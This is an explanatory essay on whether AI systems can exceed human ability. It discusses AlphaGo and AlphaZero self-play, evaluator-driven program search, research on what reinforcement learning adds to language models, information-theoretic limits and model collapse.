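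Some people said that AlphaGo won only because it had so much human data. According to *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, from If Anyone Builds It, one could still have argued that AlphaGo played at a human level but more consistently, which is the kind of gain that pooling gives. AlphaGo Zero trained without human games, and AlphaZero extended the method to other games.

| Program | Human games used | Games against itself | Training time | Match result |
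| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo (2016) | 160,000 | tens of millions | several months | 4–1 against Lee Sedol |
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | none | 4.9 million | 3 days | 100–0 against the 2016 AlphaGo |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | none | 29 million | 40 days | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |
| AlphaZero, chess | none | 44 million | 9 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses against Stockfish |
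| AlphaZero, shogi | none | 24 million | 12 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
| AlphaZero, Go | none | 21 million | 34 hours | 60–40 against the 3-day AlphaGo Zero |

AlphaGo Master, a later version that still used human data, had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games. Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs. AlphaZero's training times look short partly because Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate the games. During play, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second while Stockfish examined 70 million, so it didn't win by examining more positions.

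Another AlphaGo Zero experiment compared self-play with learning from human examples. Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. This network played better at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program beat it within the first 24 hours of training. Past a certain point, the self-taught program apparently improved by playing less like human experts.

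AlphaGo Zero found many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later came to choose previously unknown variations over them. Human beginners learn early about "ladders", a way of capturing stones that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training.

### Move 37

In the second game in Seoul, AlphaGo played move 37 at a point that most professionals would not have considered. Kahn (2026) writes in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* that the expert commentators were all convinced AlphaGo had blundered. The move later proved to be a key to AlphaGo's victory.

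Fan Hui, quoted by Google Arts & Culture, says AlphaGo calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a player would choose the move. That estimate presumably came from the policy network's training on human games. A program that imitated those games exactly would have played the move about once in 10,000 tries, and one that always picked the most probable human move would never have played it. AlphaGo chose it because its search also used estimates of who would win, based on the results of games.

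Still, move 37 is weaker evidence of superhuman performance than its fame suggests, and much weaker than the 100–0 result. It is only one move, and a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a human playing it is not zero. Google DeepMind gives the same odds for move 78 of the fourth game, which Lee Sedol played and which helped him win, so people can evidently find such moves too. Move 37 does show that a program can choose a move its human data made very unlikely, and that experts watching may not recognise how good the move is.

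### The same loop outside games

Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve apply a similar idea to computer programs. *MILP-Evo* (2026) says the common pattern is "to separate proposal from evaluation". A language model proposes programs, and an automatic evaluator, a verifier that can give a graded score, determines which are kept.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes AlphaEvolve as a system that starts with instructions, a first program and an evaluator, all supplied by a person. The system repeatedly picks a program from its database, has a language model modify it, and runs and scores the new version. The new version is added to the database if it is correct and ranks near the top. The system also keeps some variety in the database to avoid getting stuck with near-copies of a single program.

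For mathematical problems, the program may directly construct the object that mathematicians want. More often, as *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains, the program searches for it. The evaluator gives the program a fixed amount of time and scores it by the best object it finds. One call to the language model, which takes a lot of compute, can therefore lead to a huge number of attempts that each take very little.

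There is an important difference from AlphaZero. AlphaEvolve's language model does not learn from the scores, as *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out. Its parameters stay the same throughout, and only the collection of programs improves. (Training a language model on such scores is also possible, and is a form of reinforcement learning.)

The evaluator lets the system benefit from the model's rare successes. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 improves on the best program so far. A person who asked the model once would almost certainly get no improvement. After 5,000 proposals, the chance of at least one improvement is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. The evaluator will pick out the improvement, and the next round will start from the better program. Pooling does nearly the opposite, because it discards rare answers.

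Seddas, Shashkov and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Towards Better Codes*, used this approach to look for error-correcting codes, which add extra bits to a message so that the receiver can repair damage. One code they found turns a 21-bit message into a 172-bit string. Any two such strings differ in at least 66 places, so the receiver can correct any 32 errors. A computer can check all of the roughly two million possible messages, so the score is exact.

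The search found seven codes that beat the best known. Together they led to 22 improvements in the tables that record the best code of each size, and the tables' maintainer has checked the results. Seddas and colleagues combined the search with expert supervision and redirected it with new strategies when progress stalled. But the codes are better than any that people had found before, even with computers, so nobody could have supplied them as examples.

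However, an exact score helps only if the model has a realistic chance of proposing something useful for the evaluator to select. *Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement* (2026) reports a run of a similar system, ShinkaEvolve, on the Korenblum constant, a number in mathematical analysis whose exact value is unknown. The best published lower bound was 0.3554. Using Claude Opus 4.7, the system produced 103 programs over 100 generations. Of these, 88 matched the published bound, 15 failed, and none improved on it. The model kept making cosmetic changes to its starting program and never tried to change the structure of the proof.

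These searches can also get stuck on a good solution when a better one would look very different. *Organon* (2026) gives this as a likely reason why its system beat three rivals on one mathematical problem but did worse than the best of them on two geometric ones. One response is to give the language model more control. In *AgentDiscover* (2026), the model runs the search itself instead of proposing changes inside a loop that people designed, while a verifier still scores the solutions.

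### Work that has no score

AlphaZero refutes version (a), the claim that no machine learning of any kind can pass the human level. Its developers did give it more than the rules. They matched the network to the grid of the board, used the typical number of legal moves to set the amount of noise, and stopped games that went on too long. But none of this is information about how to play well. Where a task can be scored exactly and with little computation, the argument gives no reason to expect progress to stop at the human level. Progress may still stop below or above that level for other reasons, as it did in the search for the Korenblum constant.

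The serious objection is that most intellectual work lacks the perfect simulator and rapid practice that AlphaZero had. The rules of the game determined exactly what position would follow any move and who had won at the end, and AlphaZero could play about 1,400 games of chess a second during training. A company that tried one new strategy a week would need about 850,000 years to make as many attempts as AlphaZero made in its chess training. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) states that systems like AlphaEvolve can contribute only to the parts of science, such as algorithms, proofs and code, that have evaluators.

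An inaccurate simulator may be worse than a slow one, because a better search exploits the simulator's errors more fully. For example, if a program designs bridges in a simulator that leaves out the wind, a thorough search will find the cheapest bridge that stands up in still air, even if it would fall in wind.

The rules of a game determine how it is scored, but for other problems that can be scored, someone has to work out what the score should be. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes how experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months adjusting their goals. They discovered constraints they had not thought to state, and changed the scoring until it led to valid solutions.

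If Anyone Builds It accepts that Go is much simpler than the real world, and that science and engineering are much harder to work out from scratch. But it argues that there is no theoretical reason why an AI that can learn these subjects at all should be limited to human ways of doing them. It adds that people have been bad at judging such things, since some predicted in 1997 that superhuman Go was a hundred years away. This is a good answer to the claim that AI can't exceed human level, but it doesn't show that self-play, or anything like it, will get a machine beyond human level in a subject such as medicine.

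Programmers don't always have to write a simulator, which answers part of the objection. MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, learned to play many games better than people without being told the rules. It worked out from experience how each game responds to a move, and used this to look ahead. But MuZero still needed a real game to practise in, with attempts it could easily repeat and a clear score, which a doctor or a historian lacks.

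Richard Sutton and his Oak Lab co-founder Khurram Javed think that learning has to happen in the world itself. According to Sequoia Capital, their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. A system can therefore learn only an approximation of the world, which it must keep updating. Learning in the world avoids the problem of flawed simulators but gives up the speed that made AlphaZero possible.

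### Ineffable Intelligence

David Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is the most direct attempt to extend AlphaZero's approach from games to every other domain. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by one of the company's main investors, describes the goal as a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge through its own experience, from basic motor skills to major intellectual breakthroughs. It would learn without pre-training or imitation, "in a world built to teach it".

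If that world is a simulation, the plan seems to conflict with Sutton's hypothesis, because a designer must decide what the simulation contains. Chess needs only a board and a short list of rules, but a world in which an agent could discover chemistry would need matter that behaves like real matter. If the agent instead learns in the real world, it will face the same slow experiments and unclear results as human scientists. Silver's company might have a way around this, but the announcement doesn't describe one.

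A system that starts from nothing must also rediscover what people already know. In Go, AlphaGo Zero needed only three days to match and surpass what people had learned over thousands of years, but nobody knows how long such a system would take to rediscover physics. A system that begins with human text can skip that step. Silver would reply that this system also takes on human errors, and the experiment with the human-trained Go network gives him some support.

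Kahn reports that the company's April 2026 funding round valued it at $5 billion. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government investment programme, has invested in it alongside the state-owned British Business Bank, and gives the start-ups it supports access to the country's largest AI supercomputers. In June, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a deal for computing power that includes Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. In September the company brought in six senior staff with the title of co-founder, including Junhyuk Oh, who did early work on getting AI to invent better reinforcement learning methods.

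As of early December 2026, Ineffable Intelligence had apparently published no technical results. The case for its method therefore rests mostly on what Silver and his colleagues did at DeepMind, in games with a clear winner and in mathematics with a proof checker.

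## Whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities

AI companies mostly train a base model to predict human text, then have it learn by trial and error through reinforcement learning with a verifier, which usually makes it much better at mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about whether this second stage teaches a model to solve problems it could not solve before or only makes it better at finding solutions it could already produce occasionally. If the second view is right, what the model learned from human text still limits it after reinforcement learning.

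### Learning from checked answers

The usual name for this second stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A widely used version, known as GRPO, repeats four steps for each problem:

1. The model writes a group of answers, often eight, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. A verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. In mathematics it usually compares the final answer with a known one, and in programming it runs the code on test cases.
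3. The training program calculates each answer's advantage, meaning how much better it did than the group as a whole.
4. Training changes the model's parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and answers with a negative one become less probable.

The advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − r̄) / σ,

where r_i is its reward, r̄ is the group's mean reward and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The change in the parameters is proportional to

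Σ A_i ∇ log π(y_i),

where π(y_i) is the probability the model gives to answer y_i, and ∇ log π(y_i) is the direction of change that raises it fastest.

Suppose two of eight answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. A correct answer has a larger advantage when fewer answers are correct. If only one of the eight is correct, its advantage is about 2.65.

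If all eight answers are wrong, every reward is 0 and so is the mean. Every advantage is then 0 (programs add a tiny number to σ to avoid dividing by zero). The update is therefore zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem, however good some of its failed attempts were.

A model cannot learn to solve a problem from its own attempts unless at least one of them succeeds, which is a new form of the argument's first premise. AlphaZero rarely had this difficulty because when a program plays itself, one side usually wins, even if both play badly.

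Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, work out how often a group gives the model something to learn from. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of G attempts contains both successes and failures with probability

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G.

For groups of eight, this is 99% when p is one half, about 8% when p is 1%, and 0.8% when p is 0.1%.

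The new premise is weaker than the old one. It limits a model by what the model can already do, which may differ from what people can do. It also applies to only one problem at a time. Training on other problems changes the same parameters, so a model that always fails at a hard problem may start to succeed after training on easier ones. Most replies to the sceptics depend on this effect.

### Base models with many attempts

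The best-known evidence for the sceptical view is in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a runner-up for best paper at that year's NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Yue and colleagues gave base models many attempts at each problem and compared them with versions of the same models trained with reinforcement learning.

They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. To estimate this reliably, researchers sample n attempts, count the correct ones, and calculate the chance that k attempts drawn from the n include a correct one.

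Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256 at the same time. Suppose a test has two problems, and a base model solves the first on 30% of attempts and the second on 2%. Training then raises the first figure to 90% but cuts the second to zero. With one attempt at each problem, the average score rises from 16% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each, it falls from nearly 100% to 50%, because the base model would almost certainly solve the second problem at least once and the trained model never would.

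Yue and colleagues found roughly this pattern. For mathematics, they tested Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Qwen2.5, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, on six sets of problems. They also ran tests on programming and questions about images, using starting models that already had some training beyond text prediction. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the starting models caught up and usually overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest starting model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its reinforcement-trained version did.

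To follow the effect during training, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested it on 821 others. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
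| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

After step 150, the one-attempt score rose by another 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on new ones, so the later training seems mostly to have improved the model on the problems it was trained on. The decline in pass@256 is steady but small, and it doesn't appear on every problem set. All six training algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared slightly raised pass@256 on MATH500, an easier set.

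The base model solved 23 of the 30 questions on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of about fifty programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had not solved.

With hundreds of attempts, a model could get some answers right by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the working behind the correct answers to the hardest school-level problems that the base model had solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems. Luck is even less likely to explain the programming results, because it is very hard to guess a program that passes all its tests.

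Training can make a model lose solutions because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one. When training raises the probability of the correct answers in a group, it can take some of that probability from other correct answers that the model didn't happen to write. *BroRL* (2025) derives a term in the update that can have this effect, and shows that it shrinks as the model makes more attempts per problem. In a simulation, correct answers stopped losing probability once the groups were large enough. Yue and colleagues also tried groups of 32 attempts instead of 8, which helped a little, but the base model still overtook the trained one.

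They suggest that games turned out differently because a language model has vastly more possible outputs than a Go program has moves, so it would almost never reach a correct solution by trying things at random. It needs the base model to make sensible attempts, but most of those attempts resemble what the base model would have written anyway. The few that don't are usually nonsense, which training discourages.

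Distillation, in which a model learns to copy worked solutions written by a stronger model, did extend what a model could solve. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on solutions by DeepSeek-R1 solved considerably more problems than its base model, however many attempts the two were allowed. This is what one would expect if the original argument were right, since the examples were better than the learner's own solutions.

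### How little it takes to improve a model

If the solutions are already in the model, a little training might be enough to bring them out, and several experiments suggest that it is. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports significant gains in mathematical reasoning from training on very few problems, or even one. The model could hardly have learned much mathematics from so few problems.

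*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school-level problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model failed them when it always picked the most probable token, but when it sampled its answers, it was right on 23.5% of single attempts and solved all 29 problems within 64 attempts. Much of the benefit of a short training run came from learning to format answers properly, though longer training added a modest gain in reasoning.

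A model can improve even when the reward doesn't depend on its answers. *SARL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for the shape of its reasoning. It groups similar steps together, maps how the model moves between the groups, and gives a higher reward when the map has tight local clusters and short paths between them. With this reward, Qwen3-4B averaged 72.2% on four sets of mathematics problems, compared with 71.7% when it was rewarded for correct answers and 64.5% before either kind of training. But Qwen3-4B was already a strong reasoning model, so the experiment doesn't show how it first acquired that ability.

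How much reinforcement learning improves a language model depends heavily on how much text the model has already been trained on. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) applied the same reinforcement learning to a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-2, at different points in its training on text. When the model had read 34 billion tokens, practice on arithmetic problems raised its accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. When it had read 3.9 trillion, the same practice raised its accuracy from 2.5% to an average of 82%. Rewarding answers at random at that point added only 4.3 points, so most of the gain came from rewarding correct answers. Both sides can cite this result, because reinforcement learning barely helped the model early in its training but greatly improved it later.

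### Making each step more reliable

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reply to Yue and colleagues in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*. They argue that a model can become able to solve hard problems just by making fewer mistakes on easy ones.

Suppose a problem takes five steps, and a model gets each step right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, it gets all five right with probability

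0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024.

If practice on single steps raises the 30% to 70%, the probability becomes

0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17.

The model's success rate on five-step problems has risen from about one in 400 to one in six, without practice on any five-step problem. Practising the whole problem would have been much less efficient, because a group of eight attempts at one step contains both successes and failures about 94% of the time, while a group of eight at all five steps contains a success only about 2% of the time.

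To test this, Wang and colleagues invented four kinds of symbolic calculation that the models could not have memorised. One uses moves along a number line written in coded letters, and another uses turns of a Rubik's cube. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models of roughly 3 to 12 billion parameters on 12,800 single-step problems, then tested them on 800 problems of two to five steps. Of the problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, it solved 22.6% at least one time in eight after training. Its average success rate on this 22.6% was about 60%.

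Wang and colleagues go too far in treating the earlier failures as a sign that the models lacked the ability altogether. At a success rate of 0.0024, a model would still succeed at least once in 128 attempts about 27% of the time, and at least once in 1,024 attempts about 92% of the time. By their own statistical rule, 128 failures in a row show only that the true rate is probably below 2.3%. They are using "impossible" to mean "rarely found", which is what Yue and colleagues had already said.

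But the same arithmetic makes the distinction less important as problems get longer. Over twenty steps, a model that gets each step right 30% of the time succeeds about once in 29 billion attempts, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds in 36% of attempts. Nobody would see the first model succeed, even though it could in principle produce the same solution as the second.

The training also made Llama and Gemma less accurate at some single steps they had previously been good at, because it maximises the average reward and can worsen one skill while improving another. This mostly did not happen with Qwen.

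### Learning to combine skills

Better steps help only if the model can combine them, and the evidence on this is mixed. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of mathematical skills, with each skill taught separately. The models often scored above 69% on each skill but mostly failed at problems that needed both. On problems that needed a new kind of strategy, accuracy usually stayed near zero.

*Select and Improve* (2026) may explain some of these failures. Its model practised on problems with three to five linked parts. When the model had first seen worked examples with two parts, reinforcement learning extended the skill to longer chains. Without those examples, it brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part separately. The paper notes that this result is in tension with work by Yuan and colleagues in 2025, who found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to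 combine skills it already has.

A model may therefore need a few combined examples to get started, just as the small model that chained facts from different experts needed two-step examples. After that, the skill does seem to spread. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on two-part problems and tested them on three-part ones. A 4-billion-parameter model reached 69% accuracy, compared with 40% after training on ordinary problems, and a 30-billion-parameter model reached 78%, compared with 58%. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but that practicing only the separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

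Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied the number game Countdown. Given 3, 5, 7 and the target 56, a player could answer (3 + 5) × 7. They drew each solution as a tree of operations and tracked which tree shapes a model could handle. After reinforcement learning, models solved puzzles with more numbers than those in their training and found solutions with tree shapes that were absent from it. Some lopsided shapes remained difficult throughout training. Park and colleagues point out that a pass@k score would not have revealed these results, because it counts solved problems regardless of how the model solved them.

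The need for a few examples that combine skills is only a small limit on models that learn from human examples, because human writing is full of arguments, proofs and programs that combine several skills. The experiments leave open whether a model can find a kind of combination that people have never used.

### Help with problems just out of reach

A model learns nothing from a problem it always fails, so one remedy is a curriculum, a selection of problems of the right difficulty. Cai and colleagues built one that gives the model 256 attempts at each training problem and sorts the problems by how many attempts the first success took. A teacher model then writes worked solutions to a few problems at the edge of the model's ability, including some the model never solved, and the model learns to copy these solutions. Finally, reinforcement learning makes the new methods reliable. The cycle runs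 three times.

Cai and colleagues tried this on five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, using three sets of competition-style problems. The curriculum raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while standard reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The starting models failed to solve 538 problems after 256 attempts. The curriculum-trained models solved 226 of these but failed at 38 that the starting models had solved.

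The teacher makes the result hard to interpret. It wrote only 20 to 43 solutions per round, far fewer than in ordinary distillation, but they demonstrated exactly what the model couldn't do. Cai and colleagues compare the full method only with standard training and with no training, so their results don't separate the teacher's effect from that of the carefully chosen problems. The strongest model would also have no stronger model to teach it, so its teacher would have to be a person, or the model itself with more time or better tools.

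The small average change for standard training is misleading too, because it combines a 24-point gain for Qwen3-8B on one competition with an 18-point loss for Llama on another set. Standard training raised pass@256 for Qwen3-8B on all three sets, and it did better than the curriculum on two of them. Oddly, a DeepSeek model that had already been trained to reason scored 0% on the 2024 AIME with one attempt per problem, which may mean that the test cut off or misread some of its answers.

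### Longer training

Many of these experiments used short training runs (Wang and colleagues stopped after 100 steps), so the models may not have had time to learn anything very new. The clearest evidence that longer training can help comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), which trained a model on families of artificial programming problems that it could not solve beforehand, even with many attempts. The reward stayed near zero for a long time, and then the model's accuracy rose abruptly to almost perfect.

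The formula for the advantage implies that a model that scored exactly zero on everything would never have started to improve. The model must therefore have received some signal during the long flat period, such as a very rare success, partial credit or progress on related problems. Once it starts to succeed, it improves faster, because more of its groups of attempts contain a success to learn from. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, fewer than 1% of its groups of eight contain a success, but if it succeeds once in 20, about a third do. This would explain the sudden climb.

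It is hard to describe this result as merely bringing out abilities the base model already had, because the base model failed every attempt and the trained model almost always succeeded. But the problems were artificial and came in related groups, so what the model learned on one problem helped with the next. An isolated open problem in mathematics may not have easier related problems to practise on.

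### What counts as new

The two sides often disagree less about the facts than about what counts as a new ability. The strictest test would count an ability as new only if the base model had no chance of producing the solution. But a language model normally gives every possible text at least a tiny probability, so nothing it writes would pass. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even picking tokens at random would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts, so they set the limit at what a model can do in a realistic number, such as 128 or 1,024. This is sensible, but it means that a problem beyond a model's abilities can come within them just because the model is allowed more attempts.

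For most people using a model, its success rate on the first attempt matters much more than whether it succeeds at least once in many attempts. If a base model solves a problem once in 256 attempts, the user needs a verifier to find the correct answer. For a user without one, a model that is usually right the first time can do something the base model can't.

A model's score can also rise without its reasoning getting better. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a small Qwen model on 40 tasks. They cut its written reasoning short at different points to see whether its answer changed. On 19 of the tasks, the reasoning had less influence on the answer after training than before. On tasks where the reasoning ended up with little influence, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as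 well. The model had apparently learned shortcuts for these tasks. Shortcuts still improve performance, which is what the argument about human intelligence concerns, but they are probably less likely than general methods to work on harder problems.

### When reliability is enough to beat people

Even if Yue and colleagues are right that reinforcement learning can only make a base model's rare successes common, the model could still become superhuman, like the imagined chess machine that plays only moves good humans play but never blunders. A person who gets each step of a calculation right 99% of the time will finish 500 steps without an error less than 1% of the time, while a machine that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will succeed about 61% of the time.

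The limit in their result is also the base model's best work, not the human level. Some of a model's rare successes may be solutions that no person has found, as when AlphaEvolve's evaluator picks out one good proposal among thousands. Training on such successes would make them more common. A model can also improve a lot before it reaches this limit. In the experiment with olympiad-level problems, the base model solved 69% of the new problems within 256 attempts, but after 450 steps of training the model solved only 28% at the first attempt.

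The ceiling may rise as training goes on. If practice on easier problems raises a model's success rate on harder ones from one in a million to one in a thousand, the model can begin to learn from the harder ones too. The process stops at problems that the model never solves, however much it practices on others. The near-zero scores in *OMEGA* on problems that need a new strategy suggest that such problems exist for small models after ordinary training. Nobody has shown how common they are for the best models, or that they start at the limit of human ability.

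### From small models to the largest

Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, because researchers outside the big companies can download and train them. These results may not apply to the largest models. A stronger base model succeeds at least occasionally on more problems, so it has more to learn from. The OLMo-2 experiment shows how much the effect of training can depend on this. But a stronger model may also have fewer easy improvements left to make.

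In most of these experiments, a model writes an answer and gets a score, with no chance to revise. But the agents that companies now train can run a program, read the error message and try again, which gives them information that neither the base model nor its training text contained. Yue and colleagues suggest this kind of interaction as one way to overcome the limit they found.

The AI systems that proved open mathematical conjectures in 2026 must have gone beyond the solutions in their training text, but their success doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributed. To find out, someone would have to give the base models thousands of attempts at the same conjectures, but the leading companies have not released those models.

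## Whether a system can learn anything from its own output

In reinforcement learning with a verifier, a model learns from its own answers, but the verifier adds a score to each one. Information theory seems to show that without some such addition a model could learn nothing new. According to this argument, a data set holds a fixed amount of information and processing cannot add to it, so a model can never hold more information than its data did. This is more careful than the original first premise because it limits the model to the information in the data, rather than to the level of skill shown in the examples.

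### What the data processing inequality forbids

The theorem behind the argument is the data processing inequality. Let W be something a learner wants to find out, X the data it has, and Y anything it works out from X without further contact with W. Then

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W).

I(X; W) is the mutual information between X and W, which measures how much seeing X reduces uncertainty about W. The usual unit is the bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

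Suppose a ship's captain tossed a fair coin in 1601. If nobody wrote down the result and nothing else depended on it, the surviving records contain zero bits of information about it, and a machine can only guess, however long it studies them. If one witness recorded the result, and such witnesses are right 90% of the time, the record contains about 0.53 bits. A reader who trusts the witness will be right 90% of the time, and writing more about the report won't improve that accuracy.

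*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) applies the inequality to a model that trains on its own output. If P_t stands for the model's parameters after t rounds and W for the ability it is trying to acquire, then

I(P_{t+1}; W) ≤ I(P_t; W),

because the model's new training data depend only on its old parameters and on random noise. Outside data, or a check against the truth, would break this assumption and could add information.

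The theorem therefore limits a system to the information in its data. That limit is not the human level, because no person has read more than a tiny part of what a large language model learns from. The theorem also applies to people, since no historian can recover the unrecorded coin toss either.

### Answers that the input already determines

The inequality forbids much less than it seems to, because mutual information takes no account of the work needed to reach an answer.

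Suppose someone picks two different four-digit primes and reveals only their product. There are 562,330 possible pairs, so identifying the right one takes about 19.1 bits. A product of two primes has only one factorisation, so the product already carries all 19.1 bits. If the product is 54,173,879, the number from Yudkowsky's example, a computer still needs nearly 900 divisions to find the primes. The mutual information stays at 19.1 bits throughout, so by this measure the computer learned nothing, although it could not have named either prime at the start.

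Theorems are an even clearer case. Whether a statement follows from a set of axioms is not a matter of chance, so it has no uncertainty in Shannon's sense. The inequality therefore reduces to 0 ≤ 0, and a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture gains zero bits by this measure.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) is sceptical about self-improvement but accepts this point. It says more computation can "improve access without violating the global ceiling".

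Outside help can be useful without adding new information in Shannon's sense. A proof checker applies fixed rules that the model could in principle work through itself, but it helps because it reliably does computation that the model does badly. A laboratory result adds new information about the world. A system can therefore get a very long way in mathematics and programming without new information, while in medicine it will eventually need data from more patients.

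### Information for a learner with limited time

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure of information that depends on how much computation the learner can afford. They consider every program P that can predict the data X within a time limit T, and choose the one that makes this sum smallest:

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the average number of further bits needed to specify the data given the program's predictions. For the best program, the first term is the epiplexity of the data, which measures the structure that a learner with this much time can extract. The second is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random. A page of random digits has almost no epiplexity because there is nothing to learn from it, and a page that repeats "01" also has almost none because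 a very short program predicts it.

Finzi and colleagues prove that on this kind of measure, computation alone can create information. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no reasonably fast program can distinguish from random. A million-bit string made from a 256-bit seed has only 256 bits of Shannon information, but for a learner with limited time it has close to a million.

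This theorem supports self-training less than it seems to, because the new information it describes is noise, with almost no epiplexity. Their theorem about structure is much weaker. It assumes, as most cryptography does, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and it guarantees only that epiplexity can grow with the logarithm of the size of the data. The evidence that computation creates something worth learning therefore comes mainly from their experiments.

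One experiment started with a row of 64 cells, each on or off, and updated it 48 times using a fixed rule that set each cell's new state based on its current state and those of its two neighbours. A language model was trained to predict the last row from the first. Under rule 15, the model soon predicted perfectly and had little to learn. Under rule 30, it made no progress. Under rule 54, it kept improving with more computing power and learned a lot of structure. The three rules are about equally short and take the same amount of work to run, so the value of data that a computer generates for itself depends heavily on which computation it runs.

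Even rearranging data can help a model learn more from it. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games written in two ways, with the final position either after the moves or before them. Both versions contain the same Shannon information. Putting the position first makes the games harder to predict, because the model has to work out how play could have reached that position, and models trained this way learned more structure. They were later about as good at chess puzzles as the other models and considerably better at judging which side had the advantage.

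Finzi and colleagues also write that if a model can at best match the process that generated its data, one could reasonably conclude that a model trained on human data cannot surpass humans. As a counterexample to the premise, they had a program generate a random table of how likely each of eight symbols is to follow each of the others, and use it to write a sequence of 512 symbols. The model saw the sequence but only part of the table. It learned to estimate the missing entries from the symbols so far, which the program never did because it had the whole table.

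The measure shows how much structure a model has absorbed, not whether that structure is useful for any particular task, an important limit that the paper acknowledges. But the measure makes sense of cases like AlphaZero, where a page of rules led to a network with megabytes of chess knowledge.

### Model collapse

Training on its own output can also make a system worse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, used it to generate a data set of the same size, trained the next model on that, and continued for nine generations. They called the resulting decline model collapse.

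The first model, trained on real text, reached a perplexity of 34 (lower is better). Later generations trained only on their predecessors' output, and their perplexity was 20 to 28 points worse. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced text about jackrabbits with black, white, blue and red tails. In a second version of the experiment, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, and performance declined only slightly.

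When each model is trained on the previous model's output, rare topics disappear first. Suppose each model learns its data perfectly and then writes 1,000 sentences for the next one. A topic that makes up one sentence in 100 has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of being absent from those sentences. For a topic that makes up one in 1,000, the chance is 37%. Once a topic is absent, the next model gives it a probability of zero, so it can't come back. Shumailov and colleagues show that if this goes on for long enough, only one item remains. The chance that a given item will be the one left is equal to its starting probability.

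Favouring probable text speeds this up. *A Tale of Tails* (2024) explains that low temperatures and similar settings remove rare cases from the output, which can make the next model lose whole skills. The low-temperature vote that made weak chess players' moves so useful has this drawback, because it discards rare truths along with rare blunders.

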